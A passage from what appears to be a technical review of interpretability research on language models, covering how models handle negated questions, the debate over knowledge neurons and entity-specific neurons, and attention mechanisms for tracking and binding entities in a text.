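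Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that the problem persists in recent models. They built 105,048 pairs of prompts from six existing benchmarks by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" For each model, they took the questions it had answered correctly without the negation and checked whether adding the negation changed its answer.

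The models changed their answers in only 28.9% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 62.6% (Gemma 3 27B) of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answers in 48.0% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. When an answer did change, the new one was of the right kind, such as another city, in 87% to 98% of cases. Some of the repeated answers may not be failures to process "not", since a model could reasonably treat the word as a mistake in a question as odd as "What is not the capital of Spain?"

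That wouldn't easily explain two other patterns. Models were more likely to repeat an answer they had been confident about, although being able to identify the answer should make it easier to avoid. Models also tended to give certain answers to negated questions of a given type, and they were more likely to give the answer a question ruled out if it was one of these. Yoon and colleagues found this second pattern in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark they compared.

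### From "not" to the last token

*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) had earlier traced negation to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Ablating those heads made GPT-2 less sensitive to negation on one set of sentences but, by the same measure, more sensitive on another. Yoon and colleagues examined both heads and MLP neurons, mainly in Gemma 3 12B, using questions for which the model had given a suitable alternative.

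They measured each intervention by its effect on the gap

$$g = \log P(\text{alternative}) - \log P(\text{original answer}),$$

for example between "Paris" and "Madrid". If $g_{\text{neg}}$ is the gap with the negation, $g_{\text{orig}}$ the gap without it, and $g_{\text{int}}$ the gap after intervening on the negated prompt, the shift is

$$\frac{g_{\text{neg}} - g_{\text{int}}}{g_{\text{neg}} - g_{\text{orig}}}.$$

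A shift of 100% means the intervention completely undoes the effect of the negation. If the gap is 3 with "not" and −5 without it, an intervention that lowers it from 3 to 1 has a shift of 25%.

To trace the signal's route, they replaced what attention carried between particular words with what it had carried in the question without "not". Doing this on the direct path from "not" to the last token produced a shift of just 1.3%. The shift was 15.1% for the path from "not" to "the capital of", the words that name the kind of answer, in layers 8 to 11, and 21.9% for the path from those words to the last token in layers 22 to 25. The signal therefore seems to go through "the capital of" before it reaches the last token, where the model predicts its answer. Each figure comes from a separate intervention, though, so the experiment doesn't rule out other routes.

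At the last token, negation shifted the residual vector in a similar direction across questions. The researchers averaged this shift over many questions and subtracted it at layer 24. Gemma 3 12B then gave its original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% without the subtraction. This direction in the residual stream is the best candidate for a general negation signal that changes answers, but it is not a neuron. Subtracting the corresponding direction worked nearly as well in Gemma 3 4B, where the rate rose from 13.8% to 40.1%. It worked much less well in the other two models. At layer 24, it raised the rate from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B and barely changed it in Llama 3.1 8B, although earlier layers worked better in both.

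### Heads that retrieve less and neurons that favour Paris

After the signal arrives, some attention heads retrieve less information about the original answer. One head in layer 31 gave 36.3% of its attention to words such as "Spain" in ordinary questions, but only 8.6% in negated questions that the model handled correctly. Restoring what this head normally takes from those words produced a shift of only 0.8%, so the head alone can't cause much of the change. Restoring the full output of five heads together produced a shift of 21.4%, compared with 2.1% for random heads.

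Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of" and support many cities at once, which helps keep the answer within the right category. The two roles partly overlap. Removing one of these category heads also made the original answer more likely, so that head seems to help suppress it.

To find the neurons that favour an alternative, Yoon and colleagues gave each neuron $j$ in the layers after the signal a score,

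$$S_j = \Delta m_j\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial m_j},$$

where $\Delta m_j$ is how much the negation changes the neuron's activation and the derivative is how strongly a small change in that activation affects the gap. The score estimates how much the neuron's change favours the alternative over the original answer. The top 1% of neurons, 3,533 out of 353,280, had 39.7% of the total positive score, and the top 10% had 75.5%.

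Most of the interventions used a much smaller set, the top 256 neurons. Restoring these neurons to their activations from the ordinary question produced a shift of 24.7%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. Averaged on a log scale, restoring the top 256 made the original answer about 57 times as probable and the alternative about one-twelfth as probable. These neurons therefore qualify as answer-changing units, at least as a group.

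These neurons are not negation detectors. The researchers selected them for their effect at the last token, and never showed that they respond to "not" or stay inactive in ordinary questions. A general negation detector should also be useful for every relation, but the selected neurons vary with the type of question. When the researchers repeated the selection separately for each relation, such as capitals or occupations, the top 256 neurons overlapped with the overall top 256 by only 21.5% on average.

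The most important evidence is that these neurons tend to favour the same candidates within a category, whichever answer the question excludes. For capitals, they might favour Paris whether the question excludes Madrid or Rome, which works unless the excluded answer is Paris. A neuron that represented "any capital except this one" would have to favour different capitals depending on the question.

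When Yoon and colleagues doubled the changes that negation causes in the 256 neurons, the main effect was to suppress the original answer, which became about 3,900 times less probable on average. The alternative also fell, to about a third of its previous probability, so it gained only relative to the original answer. So it would also be wrong to think of these neurons simply as "Paris neurons" that raise the probability of Paris.

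### Why the correction fails

When the model repeated its original answer, the same changes occurred but were weaker. The head in layer 31 still reduced its attention to words such as "Spain", but only to 17.2% instead of 8.6%. To test whether a stronger correction would help, Yoon and colleagues intervened on 606 questions where Gemma 3 12B had repeated its answer, so the repetition rate started at 100%.

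| Model | Original answer blocked in five heads | Changes doubled in 256 neurons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.2 | 75.8 | 66.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.9 | 58.6 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2 | 63.7 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7 | 60.0 | 54.3 |

The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model still repeated its answer. Doubling the neurons' changes had a large effect in every model, while blocking the information heads drew from words such as "Spain" usually had a small one. The combined intervention lowered repetition in Gemma 3 12B by 40.9 percentage points more than the same intervention on random components. However, the measure counts any new answer as an improvement, even a nonsensical one.

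Yoon and colleagues conclude that the model relies on suppressing the original answer and that the suppression is sometimes too weak. The experiment supports this, but it is less clear why the suppression is too weak. The researchers did not find, in any of the four models, that the selected heads gave the original answer more support in the failed cases. This counts against the explanation that confident answers are harder to overturn because those heads retrieve them more strongly.

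A training experiment provides evidence that favourite answers play a role. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to answer negated questions with an alternative to the excluded answer. The share of changed answers rose from 53.2% to 94.8% when the excluded answer was not the model's favourite, but fell from 34.2% to 18.8% when it was. The model had apparently learned to rely even more on a few stock answers.

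### An account based on building "not Y"

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion five months earlier. It used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" to test whether a model suppresses answers that fit "amphibian" or builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes mammals and other animals.

Six open models preferred the correct answer in only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, compared with more than 91% of the affirmative ones. But in at least 95% of pairs, the negation moved the preference in the right direction. For example, a model that makes "frog" 100 times as probable as "mammal" without "not", but only twice as probable with it, has responded strongly to the negation and still gives the wrong answer.

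As early as layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier could tell from the residual vector at "amphibian" whether "not" had come before it, with almost perfect accuracy. This signal resembles a marker of negation scope, but it is again a direction rather than a single neuron. The prompts also had no words outside the negation's scope for comparison.

Attention in the middle layers, around layer 14, then carried information to the last token. Zhou and colleagues multiplied the output of each attention layer by the unembedding matrix to see which words it promoted. These included "solid" when the prompt contained "not" and "gas", and "America" for "not in Asia". In more than 80% of the prompts, a language model judged at least one of the ten most promoted words in some layer to be related to the negated phrase as a whole. Suppressed words related to the original concept appeared in just over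 30% of the prompts. The researchers concluded that the models both build the negated concept and suppress the original one, but that building plays the larger part.

These percentages measure how often a relevant word appeared, not how much each process contributed to the answer. The criterion is also lenient, because with ten words from each of nine layers, each prompt had 90 chances to produce a relevant word.

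Zhou and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to look for features in the MLP layers that turn this information into an answer. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, they found a feature that promoted "Windows" and ".exe". Like Yoon and colleagues' neurons, this feature seems to promote particular answers rather than represent negation. They checked about 20 prompts by hand and found such features for only eight.

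### Where the two accounts conflict

| | Zhou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical prompt | "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" | "What is not the capital of Spain?" |
| Answers compared | Two words chosen in advance | The model's own answers with and without negation |
| Models examined internally | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B |
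| Main components | Whole attention layers, learned features | Attention heads, MLP neurons |
| Source of the alternative | A representation of the negated concept | Favourite answers within the category |
| Explanation of failures | Later attention heads push the original answer | Suppression is too weak, or the favourite is the excluded answer |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the prompts. "Not a gas" suggests a small set of alternatives, so a model can store "solid" as its opposite. "Not the capital of Spain" allows almost every city in the world, and nothing about Madrid makes Paris a better answer than Rome. A model could build a negated concept in the first case and fall back on a default answer in the second.

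The accounts conflict over whether the choice of alternative depends on what the negation excludes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it does, because "not gas" and "not in Asia" promote different words. But those prompts also differ in the kind of answer they require, which could explain part of the difference. Yoon and colleagues ran a better test, keeping the category fixed and changing only the excluded answer, and found that the neurons' preferences hardly changed.

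The two studies also disagree about how much suppression matters. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it plays the smaller role, because suppressed words appeared less often in the output of the attention layers. Yoon and colleagues measured changes in probability and found that suppression was the main effect of amplifying the MLP neurons. Both results could hold in the same model if attention mostly promotes alternatives and the MLP layers do most of the suppressing.

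The explanations of failure are harder to reconcile. When Zhou and colleagues stopped later attention heads from attending to earlier words, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. These figures are for the layer at which the intervention worked best, so they may be slightly optimistic, but they suggest that later attention counteracts the negation. After Yoon and colleagues' much narrower intervention on five heads, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct repeated 97.2% of its answers. The results may differ because those five heads were not among the ones Zhou and colleagues blocked. Applying both interventions to both sets of prompts in the same version of Llama would settle this.

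## Neurons tied to a single named entity

Some researchers have claimed that neurons specialise in a single fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, or a single entity, such as Barack Obama. The claim about facts came first, and the objections to it also bear on the claim about entities.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons for ones that express individual facts. They gave the model sentences with a blank for the answer, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Their 27,738 facts covered 34 relations, such as capital or place of birth, with about nine wordings for each relation.

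To score a neuron, they raised its activation in small steps from zero to its actual value $\bar{w}$ and added up the effect on $P$, the probability of the correct answer:

$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 P'(\alpha\bar{w})\,d\alpha = P(\bar{w}) - P(0).$$

The second equality holds because only one neuron changes. The score is therefore how much the correct answer's probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero (zero ablation). If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 40%, and zeroing a neuron lowers it to 30%, the neuron scores 0.10.

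For each wording, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons with scores above a fifth of the highest score. They then discarded any that did not recur across most wordings of the fact, to remove neurons tied to particular words or constructions. This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts about different relations.

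Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The first result is not independent confirmation, because the score already measures what happens when a neuron is zeroed. In a more informative test on web text, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first. The sentences that activated the Irish neurons most described Dublin as "the capital and largest city" of Ireland, but a neuron that responds to that phrase for any country would also fit this pattern.

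Dai and colleagues also tried to edit facts. They subtracted the old answer's embedding (the vector that represents a word at the model's input) from each neuron's output vector and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This is good evidence that the neurons are active when the model must produce the fact, but weaker evidence that they stored it, since adding a word's embedding to the output of any neuron active at that moment could raise that word's probability.

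### Facts or word patterns

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used the same search to look for neurons tied to grammar. In BERT, they found the same neuron for the plural determiners "these" and "those" with every noun they tried, and usually a different neuron for "this" and "that". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural modifiers such as "several" less probable. It also made "scattered" less probable, a word that tends to occur with plural nouns but is grammatical with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues therefore concluded that the neuron reflects which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

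Zeroing the neurons also had a small effect, reversing the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect determiner in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded 1.7% to 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, Meng and colleagues' 2022 method for editing facts by changing MLP weights. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They concluded that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

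The grammar experiment shows that the search finds neurons that matter for a prediction, whatever the prediction is about, so the search alone can't show that a neuron stores a fact. The Ottawa example is weaker evidence against stored facts, since a model could store the capital of Canada and the country of Ottawa as two separate facts. The failure with "tooth pain" is harder to explain if the edit changed stored knowledge.

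Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, found that a search for a fact's neurons often selects different ones when the fact is worded differently. Their consistency score is the number of neurons selected for at least two wordings, divided by the number selected for any wording. In Llama 3 8B, they classified 77% of facts as inconsistent under all three search methods they used. That percentage depends on a threshold, but the average score among the inconsistent facts was only about 0.03. Zeroing the weights of the neurons for one wording rarely removed the fact from other wordings. Zeroing the neurons for all the wordings worked better but doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

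Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, applied the method of Dai and colleagues to the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Eight neurons ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the prompts concerned different facts. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh attributes this to the neurons pushing the prediction towards common words such as "the". The test was small, covered only one layer, and used 20 neurons per prompt instead of the few that recur across different wordings of the same fact.

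Despite these criticisms, researchers still try to locate where models store facts. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as a standard first step in editing models and lists methods from ROME to AlphaEdit (2025) that rely on it.

### Searching for an entity cell

In 2026, Yona and colleagues looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that represent an entity instead of a fact. They varied what the prompt said about the same entity and looked at the last token of the entity's name. Dai and colleagues had instead reworded the same fact and looked at the blank where BERT predicts the answer.

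For Barack Obama, the search works as follows:

1. Give the model prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama", and record the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 such neurons in 28 layers.
2. Standardise each activation by subtracting the neuron's average over 399 generic prompts and dividing by its standard deviation over them. Call the result $z$.
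3. Give each neuron the score

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z + 10^{-6}}.$$

4. Take the neuron with the highest score as the candidate "entity cell".

A neuron with a mean activation of 20 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 200, while one with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 25. Because the mean is squared, a strongly negative activation counts as much as an equally strong positive one, which makes sense for the gated neurons in this model.

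The researchers looked for a neuron tied to each of 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places, films and other entities. For 99% of them, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5. Obama's was neuron 10941 in layer 2.

The concentration of these neurons in early layers is partly a product of the score, which favors those layers even though, as Yona and colleagues point out, nothing restricted the search to them. In early layers, the vector at "Obama" has had little chance to absorb information from "origin" or "role", so most neurons there vary little from prompt to prompt. Dividing by this small variation raises their scores. A neuron in a later layer could respond just as strongly to Obama but score lower because it also responds to what the prompt asks about.

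The number of prompts is another concern. The paper lists 100 attributes for its templates, but gives as a limitation that it used only two prompts per entity. With two values, the score is approximately

$$S \approx \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2}{2\,|z_1-z_2|}.$$

A neuron with values of 30 and 34 scores 512, while one that responds only weakly, with values of 1 and 1.001, scores about 2,000. Among 530,000 neurons, many would have two nearly equal values by chance.

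The results suggest that most of the top neurons are not such accidents. Yona and colleagues repeated the search on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model trained further to follow instructions, and found the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. If the two values had agreed only by chance, the changes to the weights would probably have produced a different top neuron more often. Still, a score based on many prompts would make the choice of neuron more reliable for any particular entity.

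### Suppressing the cell

Yona and colleagues tested whether the model uses a candidate neuron by multiplying its activation by factors from 1 down to −3. They measured recall by the log-probability of correct answers, relative to what the model gives for unfamiliar names. At a factor of −3, the score for Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump, the comparison entity, fell only to 0.996.

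They then applied the test to all 200 candidates, and 131 passed. A candidate passed if suppressing it caused a substantial loss for its own entity without making the model's output break down. The failures included all 16 candidates in layer 0 and the only two outside the early layers, which were for "Power" and "Saw".

Yona and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the neurons are necessary, but negative ablation only shows that reversing a neuron can block recall. Suppose the Obama neuron contributes $a$ towards Obama and five other neurons each contribute half as much. Without the Obama neuron, $2.5a$ of the original $3.5a$ would remain, perhaps enough for the model to answer correctly. Multiplying the neuron's activation by −3 would instead bring the total to $-0.5a$. A test of necessity would have to measure how much recall is lost when the activation is set to zero.

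The comparison with Trump is also an easy test to pass, because the Obama neuron may be nearly inactive on prompts about Trump, so reversing it would change little. The result confirms that the neuron distinguishes the two presidents, but reversing a different neuron that is equally active at the same token would be a better comparison.

### Activating the cell without the name

The second test is more impressive. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the vector at X to an average over many entities, so that the model would treat X as an entity of no particular identity. They then set the candidate neuron to

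$$m + \alpha(v - m),$$

where $m$ is its activation for the average entity, $v$ its activation when the real name is present, and $\alpha$ the strength of the intervention.

The experiment used the 131 candidates that had passed the suppression test, with two questions for each. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens. With the real name in the question, the model answered 109 of the 262 questions correctly, and the main comparison used only these 109.

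| What the model received at X | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity and the wrong entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| Average entity and the right entity's neuron | 63.3% |

One neuron usually worked as well as several. Of the 79 entities in this comparison, 41 passed with only the top neuron and 42 passed with a larger set.

The researchers chose the strength separately for each entity, from nine values between 1 and 200, and reported the best result. This inflates the success rate, but it can't explain most of the difference. Suppose the right neuron were really no better than the wrong one, with a 1.8% chance of success at each strength, and that the nine attempts were independent. The chance that at least one would succeed is

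$$1 - (1-0.018)^9 \approx 15\%,$$

far below 63.3%.

The high strengths matter more for interpretation. At $\alpha = 200$, the neuron's activation is 200 times as far from its average as when the model reads the name. Its output vector would then dominate the vector at X. Success at that strength shows that the output vector points towards something specific to the entity, but not that the neuron's normal activation is enough to identify the entity. Using one realistic strength for all entities, fixed in advance, would test whether it is enough.

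The neuron might also promote words associated with the entity without giving the model access to facts about it. For example, a neuron for Paris that made "France" more probable after any prompt would help the model answer which country Paris is in. The wrong-neuron comparison doesn't rule this out, because the neuron for Tokyo would promote different words. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that scoring only the first token can reflect this kind of priming. A stronger test would be to ask the model many questions about the same entity and check that it gives a different correct answer to each.

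### An entity or its last word

The paper's list of all 200 top neurons contains a further clue about what they represent. Four pairs of names on the list end in the same word, and in three of these pairs, both names have the same top neuron. No other entities on the list share one.

| Names | Top neuron |
|---|---|
| Japan, Empire of Japan | Layer 1, neuron 7726 for both |
| Madrid, Atlético de Madrid | Layer 2, neuron 10473 for both |
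| Troy, Helen of Troy | Layer 2, neuron 17460 for both |
| Mexico, New Mexico | Layer 1, neuron 977; layer 4, neuron 10866 |

Japan and the Empire of Japan could reasonably count as one entity, but a city and a football club can't, nor can a city and a woman. The simplest explanation for the shared neurons is that they respond to the last word of the name, where the researchers measured the activations. The neuron for Madrid passed the suppression test for both the city and the club, so the overlap seems to go beyond a high score. New Mexico is the exception, which shows that the preceding word can matter.

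Trump is a poor comparison for Barack Obama because their names share no words. Michelle Obama would be a much better one. If suppressing neuron 10941 harmed recall about both Obamas equally, the neuron would be better described as a surname detector.

Other results favour the view that the neurons represent entities, because a detector for one particular token could not produce them. When Yona and colleagues repeated the search with misspelled and reworded versions of "Barack Obama", most versions led to the same neuron. "FBI" led to the same neuron as the agency's full name, and "Paris" in different scripts led to the same neuron as in English.

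The misspellings are the weakest part of this evidence. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that a model internally matched about 40% of words with typos to the original word, so correcting spelling is not specific to entities. The acronym and the other scripts are stronger evidence, but Yona and colleagues demonstrate each with only one entity. A neuron that responds to several written forms of a name could also respond to every entity whose name ends in one of them. For example, the Paris neuron might respond to the football club Red Star Paris in every script.

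The neurons may also be part of a general mechanism that assembles words and phrases from tokens, with "Barack Obama" as one of many multi-token expressions. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found such a mechanism in twelve models. It starts in the MLP of layer 1, which combines a weak signal from the preceding token with the last piece of the word, and it operates mainly in the first 6% to 30% of layers. In a 28-layer model, that range extends to about layer 8, so it covers most of the layers where the entity neurons are. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) describes earlier reports of early-layer neurons that fire on the last tokens of famous names, but also on those of compound words, ordinary nouns and typesetting commands.

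Gurnee and colleagues suggest that neurons that combine tokens may also serve as key-value stores, which would let one neuron both recognise a phrase and retrieve facts about what it refers to. If so, the Obama neuron could both detect a name and represent a person, but it would still need to distinguish Barack from Michelle to represent one person.

The search also leaves selectivity largely untested, because it finds the best neuron for a given entity without checking what else activates that neuron. Neurons in the early layers of other models often respond to many unrelated phrases, as the "prime factors" neuron in Pythia does. To find out whether neuron 10941 is similar, researchers would have to run a large corpus through Qwen and measure how many of the neuron's strong activations occur on references to Obama.

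Some entities may have no such neuron. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) found that the vector at the last token of a name does not generally contain the entire name. Recovering "France", a single token, was much easier than recovering "Mandelbrot" from its last piece, "t". This fits Yona and colleagues' finding that their method works better for popular entities, so a result from 200 popular names may not extend to rarer ones.

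### Results in other models

Yona and colleagues tested six other models and found much weaker effects outside the Qwen2.5 family. The table compares their main model with four from other families. Its last column gives the share of ten alternative forms of a name, including acronyms and other scripts, that led to the same neuron.

| Model | Passed suppression, out of 200 | Of these, passed activation | Same neuron for other forms |
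|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | – |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |

Only 2.5% of the 200 entities passed both tests in Llama and Mistral, compared with 37.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. OLMo did better than Llama and Mistral, but suppressing an entity's neuron also harmed recall about the comparison entity. Llama's neurons were the most consistent across different forms of a name, yet Llama and Mistral had the fewest neurons that passed the activation test. Finding the same neuron for different forms of a name is therefore poor evidence that activating the neuron can make the model recall facts about the entity, although ten forms are too few for a precise comparison.

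The evidence was mixed even in Qwen3-8B, a later model from the same company. The search again found mostly early neurons, but the test with Obama and Trump gave noisy results. Yona and colleagues therefore illustrate suppression in that model with London and Paris, which gave a clearer separation. They suggest that differences in training data might explain why the neurons are easier to find in some models, but they did not test this. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 123 candidates passed the suppression test, which shows that the neurons persist through further training. This isn't an independent replication, because that model started from the same weights.

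### Several layers and several routes

There appears to be no published replication of the entity-cell experiments yet. The closest independent evidence comes from *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026). It examines which layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B have to process an entity's name before the model can answer a question about it, but does not look for individual neurons.

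For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which the vectors at "Angela Merkel" needed no further processing for the model to answer "German". They then tried to skip as many of the preceding layers as possible by replacing the vectors there with those from the same sentence about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

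Across 2,000 facts per model, the shortest routes the researchers found averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen3, counting the input embedding as one step. These routes ended on average at layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen3, so facts do become available early, as Yona and colleagues suggest. But a single layer was usually not enough. When the researchers allowed routes to end later, they found an alternative for more than 80% of the facts in each model. They caution that the models may not use these alternatives in normal operation.

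They also inserted the vector from the end of the name into another prompt to check whether it contained enough information for the model to write out the full name. This worked at some point along the main route for only 12.9% of names in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen3. If the models usually recalled facts by first retrieving a compact representation of the entity's identity, one would expect this test to succeed more often. However, the models may represent an identity in a form that the test can't detect.

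The two studies are compatible if an entity neuron is one step in a longer process. In the activation test, Yona and colleagues started from an average entity and let the later layers run normally, so the neuron only had to steer the process towards one entity. But alternative routes make the suppression results harder to interpret, because a model could reach the same fact another way when a neuron is silent and still fail when the neuron actively pushes the other way. Hochman and colleagues did not study Qwen2.5-7B, where the evidence for entity neurons is strongest, so that model may depend less on alternative routes than the two they tested.

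## Keeping track of entities through a text

The entity neurons that Yona and colleagues describe would help a model recall facts about Barack Obama that it learned in training, and those facts are the same in every text. Where an apple is after a few moves depends entirely on the text the model is reading. Take a story about three boxes:

| Sentence | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apple is in Box 1 and a key is in Box 2. | apple | key | – |
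| Move the apple to Box 3. | – | key | apple |
| Put a coin in Box 1. | coin | key | apple |
| Move the apple to Box 2. | coin | key, apple | – |
| Remove the key from Box 2. | coin | apple | – |

To say what Box 2 contains at the end, a model has to store which objects and boxes the story mentions, bind each object to its box, and account for any moves. It could update all the bindings as it reads, or work out the contents of Box 2 only when asked.

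### The box task

In 2023, Kim and Schuster built a test of entity tracking from stories about seven boxes, with instructions to put, remove or move objects. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reports models' scores on this test separately by the number of operations on the box the model is asked about. If there are none, the model can copy the opening description, so those cases don't test whether it can update a box's contents.

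These early results suggested that models needed billions of parameters and a lot of computer code in their training data to track entities. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) contradicts that conclusion. In its more natural stories, much smaller models track entities well, and people are far from perfect. Part of the difficulty was therefore specific to numbered boxes. Most research on the mechanism still uses boxes or similarly simple templates, so its findings may not all apply to ordinary prose.

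### A circuit of attention heads

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the simplest case, in which nothing moves. After a list such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", Llama-7B had to complete "Box F contains the". The circuit they found has four groups of attention heads:

1. Heads at the first "F" gather information about its clause.
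2. Heads at the second "F" fetch that information.
3. A third group carries it to the last token.
4. The final group uses it to attend to "apple" and raise that word's score.

The heads mainly pass along the clause's position in the list, rather than the word "apple" or the letter "F". With 72 heads intact and all the others set to their averages, the model was right 66% of the time, the same as the full model. Random sets of heads scored about zero.

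Prakash and colleagues left every MLP layer in place, so their experiment can't show whether neurons matter. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023) included MLP layers in its search. It selected nine attention heads and one whole MLP layer for copying the values of variables, but did not examine the individual neurons in that layer.

### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, asked what marks two words as belonging together. In their main task, a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. They proposed that the model adds a "binding vector" to each word's own representation. For attribute $a$ in pair $k$, the result is

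$$\Gamma_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

where $f_A(a)$ represents the country and $b_A(k)$ the pair it belongs to. Names have a corresponding vector $b_E(k)$.

Attention can use these vectors for lookup. A head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each earlier one, and attends most where their dot product is largest. Suppose, for illustration, that the binding part is a single number, +1 for the first pair and −1 for the second. A question about Bob produces a query of −1, so its product with France is −1 and with Thailand +1. If the head multiplies these products by 3 before turning them into weights, Thailand gets

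$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{-3}} \approx 99.8\%$$

of the attention the two countries receive. Exchanging the numbers on the two countries would send that attention to France instead.

Feng and Steinhardt made this exchange in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using average differences between the vectors for first and second pairs. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Exchanging the vectors on the names had almost the same effect. When they exchanged both, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%, which is hard to explain if the interventions were just damaging the model. Random vectors left accuracy at 97% or higher.

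A person in a longer text has a birthplace, a home and a job, so the model also needs to distinguish these relations. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B arrange such bindings in a grid, with one direction for the order of the entities and another for the order of the relations. The "cells" of this grid are regions of a low-dimensional space, not single neurons. Moving a word's vector around the grid changed how strongly the model favoured that word as an answer, and the model favoured it most when the vector was in the word's own cell. Disturbing the vector along random directions had little or no effect on accuracy.

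### Several ways to look back

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes the retrieval step more fully. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information, such as "second drink mentioned". One copy, the address, is stored alongside the content that the model may need later. The other, the pointer, goes to the token where the model must answer the question. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the content to that token.

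In one experiment, a story mentioned "beer" and then "coffee", and the answer was "coffee". In a second story, the answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the second story into the first. In layers 34 to 52 of Llama-3-70B, this changed the answer to "beer", which was neither story's answer, so the vector must have encoded something like "first drink" at that stage. After layer 56, the same operation produced "tea", so by then the model had retrieved the word itself.

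Position becomes a less reliable cue in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found three kinds of retrieval.

- Positional retrieval finds the number of the clause and takes the answer from there.
- Lexical retrieval answers "What does Ann love?" by finding the word that has "Ann" stored with it, which is "pie".
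- Reflexive retrieval answers "Who loves pie?" with a pointer to "Ann" itself. Lexical retrieval can't do this, because "Ann" comes before "pie" and attention only looks backwards.

With 20 groups of entities, the positional signal explained only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's behaviour in the middle of the list. The researchers modelled the score of the answer in group $i$ as

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R].$$

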